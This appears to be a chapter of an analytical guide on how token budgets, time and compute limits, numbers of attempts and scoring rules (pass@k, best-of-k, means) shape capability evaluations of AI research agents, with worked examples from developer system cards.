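**Tokens per attempt.** A run ends when its token budget runs out, even if the agent is halfway through a promising experiment. How much the agent can do before then depends on how testers count tokens. An agent rereads much of its earlier conversation at every step, and model providers cache that text (keep it in processed form) so that rereading it takes less computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 100 million tokens, including cached text. On one task, the shortest session reached that total after only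 about 3 million uncached tokens. A report that counted only uncached tokens could state the same budget and allow about thirty times as much new text.

**Reasoning effort.** McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), limited the model's thinking to 16,000 tokens per call, in addition to a total limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Low effort doesn't end a run, so it appears in the logs only as worse decisions, not as an attempt that hit a limit. The highest setting isn't always the best, though. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have to train a language model to do better on a given test, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max scored highest at medium effort. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8 at medium and 17.8 at high, with a margin of error of 3.6 on the higher score, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens at high effort.

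**Wall-clock time.** A deadline ends the run even if tokens remain. Research agents spend much of their time waiting for training jobs to finish, so slow experiments also reduce how many tokens they can use in a day. METR (2026) saw this when it ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. After METR gave the agents several machines and let them run experiments in the background, they spent money on inference roughly twice as fast.

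An agent with too few processors for its experiments can usually keep working, but it tries fewer ideas, tests them on smaller models and repeats them less often, so it is more likely to mistake a lucky result for progress. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so raising only the token budget would have left the larger expense unchanged. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested three agents instead of one on a single machine with one graphics processor. The share of Kaggle competitions in which they won a medal went from 55.7% to 52.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The agents were competing for the same hardware, and they also got worse at picking their best entry.

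### Budgets that agents do not spend

A generous limit doesn't help an agent that stops early, as most models did in PaperBench. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the agents could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any point. Both runs used less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again. On the seven machine-learning tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used about half of its allotted time on average.

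Agents may do less work under a longer limit. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a Claude agent with a six-hour limit used 9.0 million tokens on average. With a twelve-hour limit, the same setup used 2.9 million and stopped after 0.8 hours. GPT-5's usage in the same scaffold rose from 10.3 million tokens to 16.1 million. *DeltaML-Bench* warns that running time alone doesn't show whether an agent finished quickly or quit.

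Readers therefore need to know both the agents' budget and how much of it they used. If the agents used far less than they were allowed, a scaffold that keeps them working, as METR's did in the speedrun tests, may raise the score more than a larger budget would.

### The plateau test

A tester can check whether a token budget was large enough by running the same model at several budgets and plotting the score against the logarithm of the budget. If the line is still rising at the largest budget, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do with that scaffold.

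McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below 1 point counts as a plateau by convention.

In an invented example, a model solves 30% of the tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and 42% with 10 million, a gain of 12 points from a tenfold increase. If the trend held, it would solve 54% with 100 million.

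The trend may not hold. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked agents on 134 tasks for about 38,000 hours in total and found that average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. The middle of such a curve is nearly straight, so two points from it aren't enough to tell where the curve will level off. In the invented example, an S-curve that levels off at 50% fits both measured points exactly and gives about 47% at 100 million tokens, not 54%. If the developer's threshold were 50%, the two forecasts would support opposite conclusions, and a third measurement would help more than a better formula.

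A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model. McFadyen and colleagues note that turn caps, timeouts and poor handling of long conversations produce false plateaus. An agent that quits also produces one. If a tester raises the token budget from 10 million to 100 million but leaves a 200-turn cap in place, the turn cap may limit both scores.

Most of these plots show the best score so far, which can never fall, so noise can make a flat curve appear to rise. In METR's speedrun tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make steady progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as progress before drawing its final curves.

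Testers often save money by plotting score against token budget from a single long run, recording how far the agent had got after 1 million tokens, then 10 million. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that this isn't the same as giving the agent 1 million tokens and telling it so, because an agent told to expect a week of work may plan differently from one told to expect a day. METR says it is unclear how large the effect is. If it is large, the curve will be too low at small budgets and will exaggerate the benefit of a bigger one.

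### A bound from one disclosed number

An outsider without any curve can still work out how much a limit could matter, if the developer discloses how many failed attempts hit it. Suppose the model succeeds in a share S of its attempts, and a share c of the failures ended only because the limit stopped them. The failures make up 1 − S of all attempts, so the ones the limit stopped make up c(1 − S). With no limit, at worst all of these would still have failed, and at best all of them would have succeeded. The score without the limit therefore lies between

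S and S + c(1 − S)

With S = 35% and c = 40%, the upper end is 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.61, or 61%.

By the same formula, removing the limit can raise the score to a threshold T only if c is at least (T − S)/(1 − S). If S is 35% and T is 50%, c must be at least about 23%. A developer that can show that the limit stopped fewer than 23% of its failed attempts has answered the objection about that limit without rerunning anything. This share is easy to publish, since the logs record how every run ended.

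The calculation assumes that extra budget doesn't turn successes into failures. That assumption is safe if the tester keeps the best answer, but less safe if only the last one counts. On a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. The calculation also assumes that the other failures would still have failed with more budget, which may be wrong if the agent knew about the limit and gave up on ambitious ideas because of it.

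The bound works best for token budgets and deadlines, because the logs record when either one stops a run. Outsiders can't use it to detect low reasoning effort or a shortage of processors, since an agent with either problem may finish normally with a poor result. The bound applies to pass-or-fail tasks. For a graded task, such as speeding up a kernel, an outsider would also need to know how high the score could have gone.

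### Budget curves on AI research tasks

METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, gave machine-learning engineering problems to both agents and human experts. Agents did better than the humans on small budgets and worse on large ones. The models were from the generation of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are only of historical interest.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, joelbkr recalls that the team expected the agents' scores to level off quickly. The score from a single attempt usually did, but when METR kept the best of a growing number of attempts, the score kept rising for as long as they collected data. Agents on RE-Bench can generally see their own scores, so a scaffold could have run many short attempts in a row and submitted the best one. Part of the humans' advantage on large budgets may therefore have come from how the testers used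 the agents' time.

METR's speedrun tests from July 2026 gave some newer models far more money. METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no lasting gains. The gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, well into the thousands of dollars, but the totals were small, at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

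METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speedup on this contest. On that basis, human labour becomes better value after about $3,300 of spending on Opus 4.8, or $2,300 on GPT-5.5. This repeats the pattern from RE-Bench with much stronger models, but people had already been optimising this problem for almost two years, so easy gains are rare.

Liu and colleagues covered more tasks, fourteen in all, including machine-learning research and kernel writing. They compared four agents' best solutions at different token budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Their baseline is an agent that starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best result. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so if one group has n attempts and another has m, the odds that the best one is in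 the first group are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 Elo on any task.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At first, several gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing one session was better than starting afresh. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate when the tasks were pooled. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

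On a shape-packing problem, they then split 100 million tokens in different ways. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo, which corresponds to having the better solution about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 Elo. The recommended split also beat both extremes on their machine-learning research tasks. A developer could therefore show a nearly flat curve for one long run even though the same number of tokens, split differently, would produce a higher score.

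Few other studies from 2026 plot AI research scores against budget in this way. Comparisons at a single budget are more common. Brilliantov and colleagues compared a plain coding agent with four elaborate research scaffolds, giving each system the same model, hardware and 24 hours. The plain agent matched or beat the scaffolds with every leading model they tried, so unequal hardware or time may explain some of the published gains from scaffolds.

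### AISI's results with larger token budgets

AISI has done the most systematic work on token budgets, mainly on cybersecurity tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and that newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did. Models solved some tasks only after using tens of millions of tokens.

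AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a fixed token cap lowers scores most on the hardest tasks. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so the cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those usually matter most in a rule-out evaluation. A fixed cap also makes progress look slower than it is, because it lowers the newest models' scores most.

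McFadyen and colleagues extended the work beyond cybersecurity, testing six models. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the top of testers' typical range. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Budget raised from | To | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
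| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the software benchmarks as having little headroom. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench came from raising the token budget by only about a third. Scores there rose with budget nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. A developer who reports that more tokens barely helped should therefore also report how many tokens were added.

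MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, however, found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. AISI expects extra tokens to help most where an agent can check its own work, as in code and mathematics, and least where feedback is weak. Cutting the token budget therefore risks lowering scores on kernel and Kaggle-style tasks, but AISI's results provide little evidence about how it would affect work such as choosing a research question.

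### How much budget is enough

One standard is to budget as much for each attempt as it would cost to have a person do the task, since an agent that costs more than the researcher it replaces is less attractive to use. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes, this would justify $1,200 per attempt for a task that takes a person eight hours, and $6,000 for a forty-hour task. Many tests have far smaller budgets. Tasks in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, would take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, but the agents' attempts cost a few dollars at most, according to joelbkr.

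However, human cost is hard to estimate. When METR changed its assumed labour cost for a 1% speedup from $1,000 to $10,000, the point at which people overtook Opus 4.8 moved from $120 to $14,400. Human cost is also an imperfect standard for judging the danger, because a company racing to build better models might pay more than a researcher's salary for work that takes a day instead of a month, and it can't quickly hire a thousand more experts.

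A test budget that matches what the company spends on its own agents gives a better measure of the danger, because the threshold concerns what the model could do inside that company. If staff let agents run for days on dozens of processors, a six-hour test on one processor is weak evidence of what those agents can do. The relevant figure is spending on the hardest projects, because an average would include thousands of small requests. Outsiders seldom know either figure. Matching current spending is also too lenient on a company that hasn't yet learned to use its new model well and may spend far more six months later.

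Raising the budget until the score levels off avoids both problems, and it suits a rule-out evaluation best because the conclusion no longer depends on a guess about anyone's budget. But some scores keep rising at every practical budget, and a plateau may reflect a turn cap or a single session that got stuck. A tester relying on a plateau should at least try splitting the budget between several fresh sessions.

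AISI also discusses choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This makes sense for saving money, but it doesn't show the highest score a model can reach, because a larger budget would still produce more successes, at a higher cost per success.

When a curve is still rising, outsiders can compare its slope with the score's distance below the threshold. In the invented example, the model scored 42% with 10 million tokens and gained 12 points per tenfold increase. If the threshold were 60%, the model would need another one and a half tenfold increases, or about 316 million tokens. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those rates, 316 million tokens would cost between $60 and $380 per attempt, excluding experiment compute, which is less than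 three hours of a researcher's time at METR's wage. The trend might not hold that far, but the cost of one more run would be a weak reason for a developer to stop at 10 million.

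## How the number of attempts and the way scores are combined change the result

A model's score can vary widely between attempts, even with the same scaffold and budget. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Developers therefore have to decide how many attempts to make and how to combine the scores, and either decision can move the result across a threshold.

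### Mean score, pass@k and best-of-k

The mean score is the average over all attempts. On a pass-or-fail task it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, also known as pass@1. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 79% chance in 30.

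Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. If a model solved a task in 3 of 30 attempts, the formula gives a pass@10 of 72%.

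Chen and colleagues show that using the observed success rate, c/n, as p in the first formula gives an estimate that is biased downward. Here, that estimate would be 65%. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, testers who make 10 attempts and use this method will get a pass@10 of 28% on average, when the true value is 40%. In a rule-out evaluation, this bias makes the model look safer than it is.

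*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the standard formula requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer than k attempts. The formula also gives zero whenever every attempt fails, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true probability may be higher. After 30 failures in a row, a success rate as high as 9.5% is compatible with the results at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

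On tasks with a graded score, the equivalent of pass@k is best-of-k, the highest score among k attempts. Suppose five runs speed up a program by 20×, 40×, 60×, 80× and 300×. The mean is 100×, the best-of-5 is 300×, and the best-of-2, averaged over every possible pair of runs, is 160×. Best-of-k tends to rise as k grows, as METR saw on RE-Bench, so comparing one model's best of 30 with another's best of 10 favours the first.

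### Why readers need counts for each task

Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 10% across a set of tasks. The first solves each task on 10% of attempts, so its pass@10 is 65%. The second always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is 10%, and more attempts would not raise it. The average doesn't show that the first model is much closer to being able to do all the tasks.

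The difference arises because a benchmark's pass@k averages a separate curve for each task, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains. Real models fall between the two extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran several agents ten times each on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the bugs per run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If all the bugs had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88%.

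A developer can publish the counts in very little space. *Bank-World* (2026) reports how many of its 25 banking tasks each model solved in none, some or all of eight attempts:

| Model | Never solved | Solved 1–7 times | Solved all 8 times | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% |

The Opus model was far more reliable, but the Gemini model solved slightly more tasks at least once. That lead was only two tasks and could be luck. Still, a developer could rank either model first by choosing how to combine the attempts.

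Extra attempts also help less when they are too alike. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes them more varied. For this reason, the best temperature for one small model was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for pass@100, according to Chen and colleagues. A tester who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then reports pass@30 may therefore understate what the model can do. Temperature can also affect single-attempt scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in a simpler scaffold, solved 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

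If a model gets the same low score every time, something may be blocking it. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs of the *SaaS-Bench* task on which Qwen's scores varied so much. More attempts are unlikely to help in that case, but a better scaffold might.

### When the best attempt is the right one to count

On a task that a computer can score, such as speeding up a kernel, a company could run 30 attempts and keep only the fastest program. The best score is then the result the company would get, so it is the right one to use in a rule-out evaluation, provided the company can afford 30 attempts.

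In open-ended research, someone has to recognise the good attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this can matter on 164 short programming problems. Their model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and with 100 attempts it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%. But when the researchers chose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, they solved only 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the gain. The model dates from 2021, and current models can probably judge their own work much better, but pass@k still counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, whether or not anyone could identify that attempt.

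Evaluators have good reason to count the best attempt, even in research. Reading thirty reports usually takes less time than doing the project, and one important discovery can justify 29 failures. A rare success is also a warning, because the company may be able to train the model to do regularly what it now does occasionally. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@k is not an upper limit on what such training could achieve.

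However, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold concerns fully automating a researcher's job, and an employee who sifts through thirty attempts is still doing part of that job. Errors also compound over a long project. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step project about 0.1% of the time. If a reliable check follows each step and the model can try each step up to five times, it completes the project about 73% of the time.

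For open-ended work, a sensible measure is the score an agent gets when it makes k attempts and chooses which one to submit. If this score is close to pass@k, the agent can identify its own good work, but if it is close to the mean across attempts, the extra attempts add little without a person to judge them. Reporting all three scores would settle much of the argument about which one to use.

Taking the best score also selects for runs that broke the rules or got a lucky timing, so testers should examine the top-scoring run before reporting its score.

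### How Anthropic combined attempts for Opus 4.6

Anthropic used several rules in the Opus 4.6 system card:

| Test | How Anthropic combined the attempts |
|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | Mean number of tasks solved |
| Kernels and text-based reinforcement learning | Best score, with a note that the mean also passed the threshold |
| Quadruped | Best score, with a note that the median also passed |
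| Time series | Best score |
| Second AI research suite | Weighted average over tasks, with no rule given for attempts |
| Cybersecurity challenges | pass@30 |
| Long virology tasks | Best of 5 |

Some of this variety makes sense. The threshold for the software tasks requires the model to complete most of them reliably, so a mean suits them, while the best score suits the kernel tasks. The gap in the table is more serious for the second research suite, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, just above the 0.6 threshold. If that figure comes from the best attempt at each task, the mean could easily be below the threshold. If it is a mean, the best attempts could be well above it.

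The time-series result shows how much the number of attempts can matter. On the medium version, Opus 4.6 passed the threshold in only one trial. If Anthropic ran its usual 30 trials, a random ten of them would have had a one-in-three chance of including that success. A developer that ran only ten would probably have reported that the model failed.

### A near miss on the hard software tasks

The hard subset contains 45 SWE-bench tasks that would take a person more than an hour. Anthropic set the threshold at solving more than half of them, or more than 22.5, averaged over 10 trials. It reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, which is 1.26 below that line. The result is useful practice in interpreting a near miss, although no decision about safeguards depended on it, because it belongs to an earlier checkpoint than AI R&D-4 and Anthropic had already met the earlier checkpoint's requirements.

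How much would the average change if Anthropic ran the ten trials again? For a task that the model solves with probability p, the variance in a single trial is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With 45 tasks, the variance of a trial's total is therefore at most 11.25, and the standard error of an average over ten trials is at most

√(11.25 / 10) ≈ 1.06 tasks

if the attempts are independent. A miss of 1.26 tasks is about 1.2 standard errors. In this worst case, a model whose true average was exactly 22.5 would score 21.24 or lower about 12% of the time, so the miss would be weak evidence that the model is really below the line.

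The true standard error is probably smaller, because models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In two of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the variation between runs was about 50% and 70% of the theoretical maximum. If the same held for Opus 4.6, the miss would be between 1.7 and 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of successes on each task.

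This calculation covers only luck on these 45 tasks with this setup. The tasks are a small sample of all hard software tasks, so the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 7 percentage points, and more attempts at the same tasks would not reduce it much. The calculation also doesn't account for under-elicitation. A scaffold improvement that raised the score by 1.3 tasks would have put it above the threshold.

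A small suite also makes it harder to show that a second setup is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they observed, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference on 500 tasks. By the same method, a tester needs up to 35 runs of each setup to detect a 5-point difference on 45 tasks.

There is also something odd about the number itself. Each trial produces a whole number of solved tasks, so the average of ten trials can have only one digit after the decimal point. It could be 21.2 or 21.3, but not 21.24. There are several innocent explanations:

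- Anthropic may have run 25 trials, as it did for the full benchmark. A total of 531 solved tasks over 25 trials gives exactly 21.24.
- It may have run 30 trials, as the card states for all evaluations in this area. A total of 637 successes in 1,350 attempts rounds to 47.2%, and 47.2% of 45 is 21.24.
- It may have lost some runs. If one task had nine valid attempts instead of ten, the sum of the task averages could round to 21.24.

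The discrepancy therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic did anything wrong, and the description of the threshold may be out of date. But the number of trials affects how convincing the miss is. With 30 trials, the standard error would be at most 0.61, so the miss would be at least two standard errors. Any reader can check whether a reported average fits the stated number of trials by multiplying the two and seeing whether the result, allowing for rounding, could be a whole number.

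### Excluding and repeating runs

Testers have good reasons to discard some runs, such as a server crash or a faulty grader, but the choice affects the score. If a model succeeds in 6 of 30 attempts and 5 others crash, its success rate is 20% if the crashes count as failures and 24% if testers leave them out. The 24% figure is better if the crashes had nothing to do with the model. If the model caused them, for instance by filling up the memory, they may be real failures.

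The distortion can be larger when testers decide which results to discard after seeing the scores. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, and the testers repeat every successful run to make sure it wasn't a fluke, keeping only the second result. They will record a success rate of 25%, or 75% if they repeat the failures instead. In both cases the testers could truthfully report one result per attempt and explain that they repeated suspicious runs.

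In a rule-out evaluation, readers should worry most about changes that lower the score. A developer can guard against suspicion by writing its exclusion rules before the test, applying them equally to successes and failures, and publishing the score with and without the excluded runs. If excluding runs substantially lowers the score, the developer should explain each exclusion.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found failures in grading, submission format and validation that could have affected scores. It argued that these did not change its overall picture of the model, partly because it ran 30 trials and mostly reported the best. This is reasonable if the failures are random. If a fifth of the runs are lost, the chance of at least one success in 30 trials on a task that the model solves 5% of the time falls only from 79% to 71%. But the mean falls by a fifth if lost runs count as failures, so the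 argument doesn't hold for tests that report means. It also fails if the same fault affects every run, as when a grader always rejects a valid format.

Reported results can also leave out whole tasks. In the cybersecurity part of the card, Anthropic describes 22 cryptography challenges but reports 16 solved out of 18. The web, software exploitation and reverse engineering categories each have two fewer results than described challenges, while the network category has five results for four described challenges. The three public challenges that Anthropic left out can account for only some of the ten missing ones. Outdated descriptions could account for the rest. Readers can still calculate the range of possible scores. If all 22 cryptography challenges belonged in the test, the model would have solved between 16 and 20 of them, or 73% to 91%, compared with 89% for 16 out of 18.

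### Predicting many attempts from a few

Long research tasks are expensive to run, so a developer may make only 10 attempts at each and try to predict the result of 30 or 1,000. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the success counts from n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n. For larger k, the estimate generally depends on assumptions about the hardest tasks, and adding more tasks with the same number of attempts each doesn't remove the ambiguity.

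Readers can still work out limits. If a share u of the tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, Singh and Singh show that the share unsolved after k attempts lies between

u^(k/n) and u

Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks when given 10 attempts at each. With 30 attempts, it would solve between 40% and 78% of them (its pass@30), before allowing for chance in the measured 40%. The low end applies if the unsolved tasks are impossible for the model, and the high end if all the tasks are equally hard. If the developer's threshold were 50%, the 10-attempt result could not rule out the model passing it with 30 attempts.

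The range of possible results can be very wide when forecasting far beyond the number of attempts made. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems to test how much 16 attempts per problem would reveal about the failure rate after 1,000. In the four cases they chose, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The uncertainty comes from problems that the model solves between once in 16 attempts and once in 1,000, because most of them go unsolved in only 16 attempts. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty in the two cases from the MATH benchmark fell to about 3%, so a few dozen more attempts can help more than a better forecasting method.

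Forecasters narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why the shape matters in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average over a benchmark often improves much more slowly because it includes a few very hard problems. They found that estimating the distribution of success rates across problems predicts this slow improvement better than fitting a line to the first part of the curve.

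Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, refined the approach by fitting a flexible curve, the beta distribution, to the success rates and spending more of the attempts on problems that the model has rarely solved. Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But when Singh and Singh tested the beta curve on their four cases, it overstated the remaining failures by 4.5% to 29% in three of them. In the fourth, it understated them at least 85-fold under one statistical convention. Understating failures makes a model look more capable, which is the safer error in a rule-out evaluation, but a developer can't know in advance which error the curve will make.

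These forecasts also assume that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that reflect on earlier attempts or repair their code after feedback, though many research scaffolds work this way. A developer testing such an agent would have to run the extra attempts to find out what they add.

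## What developers disclose about their setups and what a reader can infer

Most readers know only what the developer wrote down about the scaffold, the budget and the attempts. Sometimes that is enough to judge a claim that the model lacks a capability. When it isn't, a careful reader can work out which missing fact the conclusion depends on and ask the developer for it.

### The disclosure checklist

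| Fact | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Whether the score belongs to the model the company actually uses or sells, and whether refusals could have lowered it |
| Scaffold | Whether the agent could search, keep notes and save its best work, and whether staff or customers have something better |
| Tools | Whether the agent lacked something the task needs, such as web access |
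| Effort setting | Whether the model was thinking as hard as it can |
| Token and time limits | How the budget compares with the cost of a person doing the task, and with the company's other tests |
| Experiment compute | How many ideas the agent could try, and at what scale |
| Attempts per task | How rare a success the test could have caught |
| Rule for combining scores | Whether the figure describes typical or best performance |
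| Runs excluded | The range in which the full score must lie |
| Share of failures that a limit caused | The highest score the model could have reached without that limit |
| Stronger setups tried | The size of the elicitation gap |

Most of these facts are useful only in comparison. A five-hour limit means little until a reader knows that a person needs two days for the task, or that the company's staff let agents run all weekend. A reader can quantify the gap only from the last two rows. The share of failures caused by a limit gives an upper bound on the gap, and a score from a stronger setup, such as Anthropic's 427-fold kernel speedup for Opus 4.6, gives a measured value.

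A report also has to state the threshold, since readers can't judge the margin between a score and a threshold without knowing both. They need exact figures for the same reason. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a passage METR wrote for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. The passage includes Anthropic's report that the model "solves a clear majority" of an internal benchmark of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. A clear majority could be 60% or 90%, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from each.

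Readers also benefit from knowing whether someone has solved every task under the test conditions. OpenAI dropped an AI research test called OPQA after a review found that a model could not have solved some of its problems in the test environment. If a third of the tasks in a suite are impossible, no model can score above 67%, so a developer with a 70% threshold for concern would clear every model, however capable.

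Published settings are sometimes wrong, so the list of changes at the front of a card is worth reading. Anthropic released its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and six days later corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Until then, a reader could reasonably have suspected a cap that did not exist. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

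Engineers may have used an excellent scaffold that the model card doesn't describe, so a missing detail is not evidence that the setup was weak. But if the card gives no support for the premise that elicitation was adequate, its conclusion that the model lacks a capability is unproven, though it may well be true.

### GPT-6 Astra's AI research tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good one to practise on because OpenAI's verdicts on the model differed sharply between two areas. OpenAI judged that Astra reaches Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, in cybersecurity, but does not reach High, the level below, in AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of the framework describes High in self-improvement as roughly equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

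The table compares what OpenAI wrote about its tests in the two areas. It covers the card's text but not its charts.

| Fact | AI research tests | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Partly: names the model, nothing on refusals | Partly: names the model, nothing on refusals |
| Scaffold | Absent, apart from a harness that OpenAI left out of one test | Given for the expert-led tests: standard Codex with up to 64 sub-agents |
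| Tools | Partly: web access and stored datasets on one test, a development environment on another | Given for the expert-led tests: web access, debuggers, disassemblers |
| Effort setting | Absent | Given for the expert-led tests: Ultra |
| Token limit | Absent | Partly: one benchmark had a cap, but no figure |
| Time limit | Partly: five hours on one test | Partly: no limit on one benchmark |
| Experiment compute | Partly: one H100 graphics processor on two tests | Absent |
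| Attempts per task | Absent | Given for two benchmarks: five and four |
| Rule for combining scores | Absent | Given for the same two benchmarks |
| Runs excluded | Partly: cheating scores zero on one test | Partly: unintended exploits earn nothing on one benchmark |
| Share of failures that a limit caused | Absent | Absent |
| Stronger setups tried | Partly: a general statement covering all areas | Partly: the same statement |

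Anthropic disclosed more of these details for Opus 4.6, including the number of attempts and a result from a stronger scaffold, but not the token budget.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could find 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours to days to find them. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as below its "indicative threshold" for High. The text does not give the threshold.

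A reader can infer something about the missing settings from the score of 78.05%, which equals 32 bugs out of 41. OpenAI adds that the evaluation includes six tasks about auditing models for bad behaviour. These must be among the 41, because with 47 tasks no plausible small number of attempts gives 78.05%. An average over several attempts would equal a whole number of bugs only by chance, about one time in three with three attempts. OpenAI therefore probably made one attempt per bug, or used a rule that marks each bug as solved or unsolved.

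The number of attempts per bug affects how much higher Astra's score could have been. With one attempt per bug, the standard error from luck between runs could be as high as 2.6 bugs, or 6.5 percentage points, and further attempts would probably have solved some of the remaining nine. If OpenAI already counted a bug as solved when any of several attempts succeeded, there is less room for improvement. The threshold matters just as much, because Astra would have needed to solve one more bug to meet a threshold of 80%, but five more to meet one of 90%.

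**Training a small model faster.** On its NanoGPT test, OpenAI gives the agent one H100 and asks it to reach a target quality in less training time. The score is the fraction of the baseline time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.

This scale makes elicitation gaps at the top look small. A score of 50% means twice the original speed, 75% means four times and 87.5% means eight times, so a gap of 12.5 points between two strong setups can mean a doubling of speed. OpenAI mentions a time limit for the agent on this test but not its length, so a reader can't tell how it compares with METR's five-day runs on a similar contest.

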